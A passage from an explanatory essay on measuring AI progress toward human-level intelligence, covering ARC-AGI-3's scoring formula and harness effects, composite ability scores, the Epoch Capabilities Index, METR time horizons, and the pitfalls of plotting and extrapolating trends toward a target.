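That test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzles assume only what psychologists think people are born knowing, such as that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

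According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), AI systems mostly scored below 20% until 2024 and then improved quickly. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best competition entry scored 24% on it that year and 91.25% in 2026.

Hernández-Orallo points out that several versions of Chollet's test have saturated, and that each time the test had to be completely redesigned. He adds that designers make most of the puzzles by hand and calibrate them on people, and concludes that Chollet's formalism "plays no operative role in the test". To a universalist, any test that relies on a human reference will run into these problems.

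In ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, the designers use program length to check that two games are different enough. If one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions put together, the games are probably too similar. They don't use program length in the scoring. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as "definitionally a moving target".

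### How ARC-AGI-3 turns human performance into 100%

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels that build on one another.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the upper median as the baseline. If four or five people finished, that is the person in third place. An AI agent's score is then:

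level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. Here is an imaginary agent that gets through four levels:

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
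| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3/15 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4/15 | 17.1% |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |
| **Game** | | | | | **47.1%** |

Another rule limits the game score to the total weight of the completed levels, here 10/15, so an agent can't make up for a missing level by being very fast on the others. The final result is the average over all games. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, by which point it could earn at most 4% of the credit for that level.

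Only moves in the game count toward the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person would score 100%. The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level, whereas an agent that fails a level gets zero for it. If the foundation scored its human testers the same way, their average would be below 100%.

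### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software through which a model takes the test.

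ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model writes notes and carries forward whatever it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

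OpenAI had drawn attention to these features in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

Astra's results suggest that keeping the reasoning matters more than how hard the model thinks:

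| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored at least 96.7% at every setting with the Provider Adapter, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the Standard harness, where it did better with no reasoning effort than with a little.

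Comparing results across harnesses can therefore badly distort the apparent rate of progress. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

Which of Astra's two scores better measures the gap depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players remembered their thinking from one move to the next. If they had kept only their written notes, they would probably have needed more moves too. Under the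 Provider Adapter, there is almost no gap between Astra and people.

### After the human reference

By December, the ranking had changed again. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini's score shows that other companies can use their own adapters, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* had said that rival developers could not access the Provider Adapter.

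The universalists were right that the test is no longer informative at the top of its scale. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A successor that needed only a tenth of the human actions could not score above 100%.

Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected a gap in action efficiency to remain even after machines could finish the games. The foundation still doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

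Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do. The foundation thinks perception isn't what holds frontier models back, because a hand-built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game without changing how the model received the grid. On another game, the same harness left the score at 0%. The gain on the first game is good evidence that the model could read that game's grid, but weaker evidence about the other games.

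Specialised systems add to the doubt. Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 in the foundation's 2026 competition, using a system that had to run offline. The foundation warns that people can put a lot of their own intelligence into a system built for these games without improving it at anything else.

Human performance on ARC-AGI-3 is a target with a known value, though for some levels that value is based on only a few people. The size of the gap depends on arbitrary scoring choices. If the formula didn't square the ratio, an agent that needed twice the human number of actions would get 50% for the level instead of 25%. The target also reflects the ability to learn a certain kind of game, which is broader than one skill but much narrower than general intelligence. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, which will probably reopen the gap.

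### Ten abilities in one percentage

Another way to widen the human reference is to test many abilities and add up the results. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, based on a theory that psychologists derived from human test results:

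- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each ability is worth up to 10%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% in total, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The mathematics score rose from 4% to the full 10%, while both models scored 0% for storing long-term memories.

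The equal weights prioritize breadth, but no theory requires them. If mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 67 out of 110, or 61%. If storing memories counted double instead, it would score 57 out of 110, or 52%.

Adding the scores also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by an inability to form new memories. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero because each has a zero among its ten scores. It isn't obviously better, because it would hide all the progress between the two models. This target covers far more of human intelligence than ARC-AGI-3 does. Its value is 100% by definition, but how far a model falls below it depends partly on convention, including the choice of formula.

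### Games people enjoy, and a profile instead of a total

*AI GameStore* (2026) also uses games, but its scope is all the games that people could make and enjoy. Nobody can list them all, so the researchers used language models, with human help, to produce 100 simplified games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam. They compared the scores of seven models that can process images with those of people who played the same games for a short time. On most of the games, even the best models got less than 10% of the average human score. The models did worst on games that require players to remember, plan or learn how the game's world works.

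Because new games keep appearing, this test should be harder to exhaust than a fixed set. But an average over 100 games only estimates performance on all possible games, and best-seller charts reflect the tastes of people who buy games on phones and computers. The human score on each game is known, but researchers can put a value on the larger target only if they can say how the sample represents all possible games.

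Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and would compare a system's results on each with the range of results from a broad sample of adults. A system might do better than nearly everyone at reasoning and worse than most people at learning, and the profile would show both. The paper does not combine the results into a single total, so the faculties need no weights. Anyone who wants a target still has to choose a point in the human range, because a system that matches the median adult on every faculty could be far below the best people on all of them.

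## How are trends across models plotted against a target, and when do they mislead?

A profile describes one system at one time. To show progress, researchers plot many systems on one chart, with release dates along the bottom, scores up the side and a horizontal line for the target. Readers use the trend to estimate when systems will reach the target. But the researchers choose which models to include, which harness to use and how to scale the scores, and each choice can change what readers conclude.

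### Which models, and which harness

A chart of every release goes up and down, while a chart of the best score to date can never fall. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had reached 161.7 by May 2026, but GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6 that month, less than the 150.0 GPT-5 had scored nine months earlier. These figures come from a September 2026 table by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Companies keep releasing small, cheap models, so an average over all releases understates progress among the best models.

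Plotting only the best models has drawbacks too. If five models are equally good and every score contains some random error, the chart shows whichever one scored highest by chance, so the line sits a little too high. The line can also stay flat for a long time and then jump. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Someone who looked at the chart in early 2024 could easily have concluded that progress had stopped.

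A change of harness can look like a change in the models, as it did when news reports compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from two different harnesses. Keeping the same harness avoids this, but can lower the scores of newer models that rely on features the harness lacks. The safest method is to also run some older models on the new harness and draw a separate line for each harness.

### The same scores on different scales

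Suppose a test awards 100 points for optimal performance, and three models released a year apart earn 50, 75 and 87.5. Later, researchers discover that an optimal system could earn 1,000 points:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target of 100 points** | | | |
| Score | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Remaining gap | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| **Target of 1,000 points** | | | |
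| Score | 5% | 7.5% | 8.75% |
| Remaining gap | 95% | 92.5% | 91.25% |
| Log-odds | −2.94 | −2.51 | −2.34 |

With the 100-point target, raw scores suggest that progress is slowing, because the gain falls from 25 points to 12.5. The remaining gap suggests steady progress, because each model halves it. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the score divided by the remaining gap. They stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 59%. On this scale progress slows only slightly, with the gain falling from 1.10 to 0.85.

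All of these descriptions are correct, and the best one depends on the purpose. A company that pays for every mistake will care about the remaining gap, because halving the gap halves its costs from mistakes. A student who wants as many right answers as possible will care about the raw score.

The higher target makes progress look much slower, even though the models' answers are the same. The remaining gap halved each year under the old target, but under the new one it shrinks by about 3% and then 1%. If each gain continues to be half the previous one, the models will approach but never pass 100 points, which is the whole of the old target but only a tenth of the new one.

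Only the comparison between models stays the same after the change, with the second model still 25 points ahead of the first. With a universal target that nobody can calculate, researchers can't tell which half of the table applies.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some scales leave out the target altogether. They are useful for long trends because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Epoch's index joins many short-lived benchmarks together using item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

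expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same improvement therefore looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

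A computer estimates C, D and α together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. In the original version, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no release dates, yet the best models' abilities rose in roughly a straight line over time.

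C and D appear in the formula only as a difference, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. The unit is also arbitrary, because changing the slopes can compensate for a change of unit. Epoch fixes the zero point and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless by themselves and that the index has no maximum.

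Percentages of the index are therefore also meaningless. The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, discusses a claim that the top model's lead over other models has shrunk from 26% to 6%. But such percentages depend on the scale used. GPT-5 is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the current index and 46% above it on Ho and colleagues' original scale, where the two models have abilities of 2.65 and 1.81.

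Ratios between differences do make sense, because the zero and the unit cancel out, so Epoch can say that progress has sped up. Its September analysis found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. Ho and colleagues had earlier found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, but their method also detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. The September analysis makes the speed-up more credible, but it uses the same kind of data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

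The highest score in Epoch's September table is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. The website Globaia lists a newer top score of 174, but it lists the original GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in Epoch's table. The two top scores therefore probably come from different editions of the index, since scores can shift whenever Epoch adds results.

The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A single number hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

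Gaps between models can also be misleading, because an average rate of progress is a poor way to convert points into time when the leading score rises in jumps. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best models with freely downloadable parameters have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. At an average rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months.

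### Time horizons and demand scales

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The scale has a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one.

The horizon agrees fairly well with the index. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon:

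horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives about three hours for GPT-5, which has an ability of 2.65 on their scale. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that still holds, a rise of 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months.

When a horizon doubles from one hour to two and then to four, the gains in hours double, while the gains in logarithms stay the same. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons to make the trend roughly straight. The scale matters even more when the plot includes a target, such as 160 hours, about a month of work. A model with a four-hour horizon is only 2.5% of the way there in hours, but it needs just over five more doublings, which would take less than two years at one every four months.

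The 160-hour target is a choice, and METR's scale has no maximum. But in May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so a model past that point could improve a great deal without METR being able to say by how much. The horizon also depends on the kind of task, and a system that can do a month of programming may still be unable to do an hour of another kind of work.

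The general demand scales that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 rate what each question requires. With ratings like these, a tester can plot a system's success against the demands of the questions instead of reporting one average. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) explain in *On the Measure of a Model* that two systems can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. A demand scale can show how much harder the questions have to get before a system starts to fail. But the highest rating describes only the most demanding questions someone has thought of, so it can't be taken as the score of an optimal system.

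### A flat trend and a rising one

Scales with and without a target can disagree about the same models. SuperARC's scores stay at or near zero while the Epoch index rises:

| | Release | Epoch index | SuperARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 0.000 |
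| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 0.000 |

The rise after GPT-5 is small but probably real, because the 90% intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both lie entirely above 150. Those two models' scores are too close to rank them. The index rose by nearly 25 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that corresponds to about five doublings of METR's horizon, or roughly a factor of 30.

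The two tests may measure different abilities, which wouldn't be unusual. Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI didn't necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences. However, Hernández-Orallo found that C-test ONE, which comes from much the same theory as SuperARC, ranks models much as the index does. So if SuperARC does measure a separate ability, it must be narrower than finding patterns in series.

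The questions may also be too hard to separate the models, which testers call a floor effect. On a hypothetical benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 180, Epoch's formula gives GPT-5 a score of 0.2% and GPT-5.2 a score of 0.4%. The odds of a right answer would double, but on 100 questions both models would probably get nothing right. A floor effect could explain why almost no model found a rule in SuperARC. It can't explain why ChatGPT-4.5 described every string correctly and ChatGPT-5 described none, because a score that is already near zero can't drop much. The harness or the marking is a more likely cause of that drop.

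A badly placed target makes the low scores look worse, but it can't cause the zeros, because moving the target line on a chart doesn't change the scores.

One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Testers would give the old and new models fresh strings, ranging from very easy to very hard. They would test each model twice, once with SuperARC's simple prompt and once with a harness that lets the model run its formula and correct mistakes. They would mark every answer by running it.

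If the newer models did much better with the second harness, the original harness was the problem. If they failed with both but their original answers were correct when run, the marking was wrong. If they beat the older models on easy strings and all the models failed on the hard ones, SuperARC has a floor effect. If the newer models still did no better on easy strings with every aid, SuperARC would be measuring an ability that the index doesn't. To check the target, the testers would also have to run the search program behind SuperARC's ideal system on the same strings and mark it the same way.

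Until someone does this, the most plausible reading is that a floor effect hides any progress in finding rules, and that the harness or marking caused the newer models' scores to fall to zero. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped. The index is better evidence of progress, but only on the kinds of task its benchmarks contain.

### Extending a trend to a target

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, used a trend to predict how large a model would have to be to reach a target. Their test, the Survival Game, counts the wrong answers a system would try before it reached the right one. Large counts are rarer than small ones, and the researchers describe how quickly they become rarer with a power law:

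P(x) ∝ x^(−α)

P(x) is the probability of x failures, and α is the decay rate. If α is above 2, the average number of failures is finite. If α is above 3, the variance (the spread of the counts around the average) is finite too. Zhan and colleagues say that a system with α above 3 has reached the Autonomous Level, because it can find answers reliably without supervision. Their target therefore has a known value, unlike AIXI's score.

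For general language, they showed each model the beginning of a text from the internet and counted as failures the words it ranked above the writer's actual next word. They measured α for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and plotted it against size, with both axes logarithmic. They then fitted a straight line to the points and extended it to α = 3.

The line reached 3 at about 10²⁶ parameters. Zhan and colleagues assumed that the largest model developers could train at the time had a trillion parameters, and that this limit would double every 18 months. On that basis, a model of 10²⁶ parameters is 70 years away. For mathematics, law and programming, the line reached 3 at about 10¹⁸ parameters, which is roughly 30 years away.

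The models in the fit differ in size by a factor of 144, and the projection extends the line by a further factor of about 10¹⁵, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in the predicted date. Suppose the largest model has a decay rate of 1.5, which has to double to reach the target. If each tenfold increase in size raises the rate by 4.7%, the target is 15 tenfold increases away. If the true figure is 7%, the target is only about ten away, and the predicted date is 25 years earlier.

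Zhan and colleagues point out that on many tasks the curve already bends downwards for the larger models, so their straight line is too optimistic for those tasks. Models also improve for reasons other than size. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, although their estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. On the Epoch index, the largest Qwen2.5 model scores 129, and less than two years after that model's release the best model reached 162. A chart of decay rate against size can't show progress that comes from better training or from reasoning before answering.

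The target may also be out of reach. If a text continues "she poured herself a cup of cocoa", a model that ranks tea, coffee and water above cocoa is counted as failing three times, even though its guesses were sensible. No model can predict every choice a writer makes, so even an ideal one might have a decay rate below 3. Zhan and colleagues assume that counting failures until the model reaches the writer's own word gives the same decay rate as counting them until it reaches any good answer, but they haven't verified this.

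Even when a target's value is known, the predicted date depends heavily on which target is chosen. By Epoch's formula, a model needs an index of about 167 to score 99% on ARC-AGI and about 203 to score 99% on WeirdML, although the two benchmarks are equally difficult at the 50% mark. If the index rises 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's 162.5, models would reach 99% on ARC-AGI in about four months and on WeirdML in nearly three years.

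If the target is unknown, a trend can at best give the earliest date when models could reach it. For example, a tester might be able to prove that a model's gap is at least 30 bits. If models improve by 10 bits a year, they need at least three years to close it, but they could need much longer because the true gap could be 300 bits.

Researchers also cannot infer the target from the trend itself. Many scores follow an S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and levels off near its ceiling. Suppose the odds, meaning the points earned divided by the points still missing, double with each new model. If the ceiling is 100 points and the first model earns 1, the next two earn 1.98 and 3.88. If the ceiling is 1,000 points, they earn 2.00 and 3.99. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference, but the first curve reaches half its ceiling, 50 points, after about seven doublings,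 while the second reaches half its ceiling, 500 points, after about ten.
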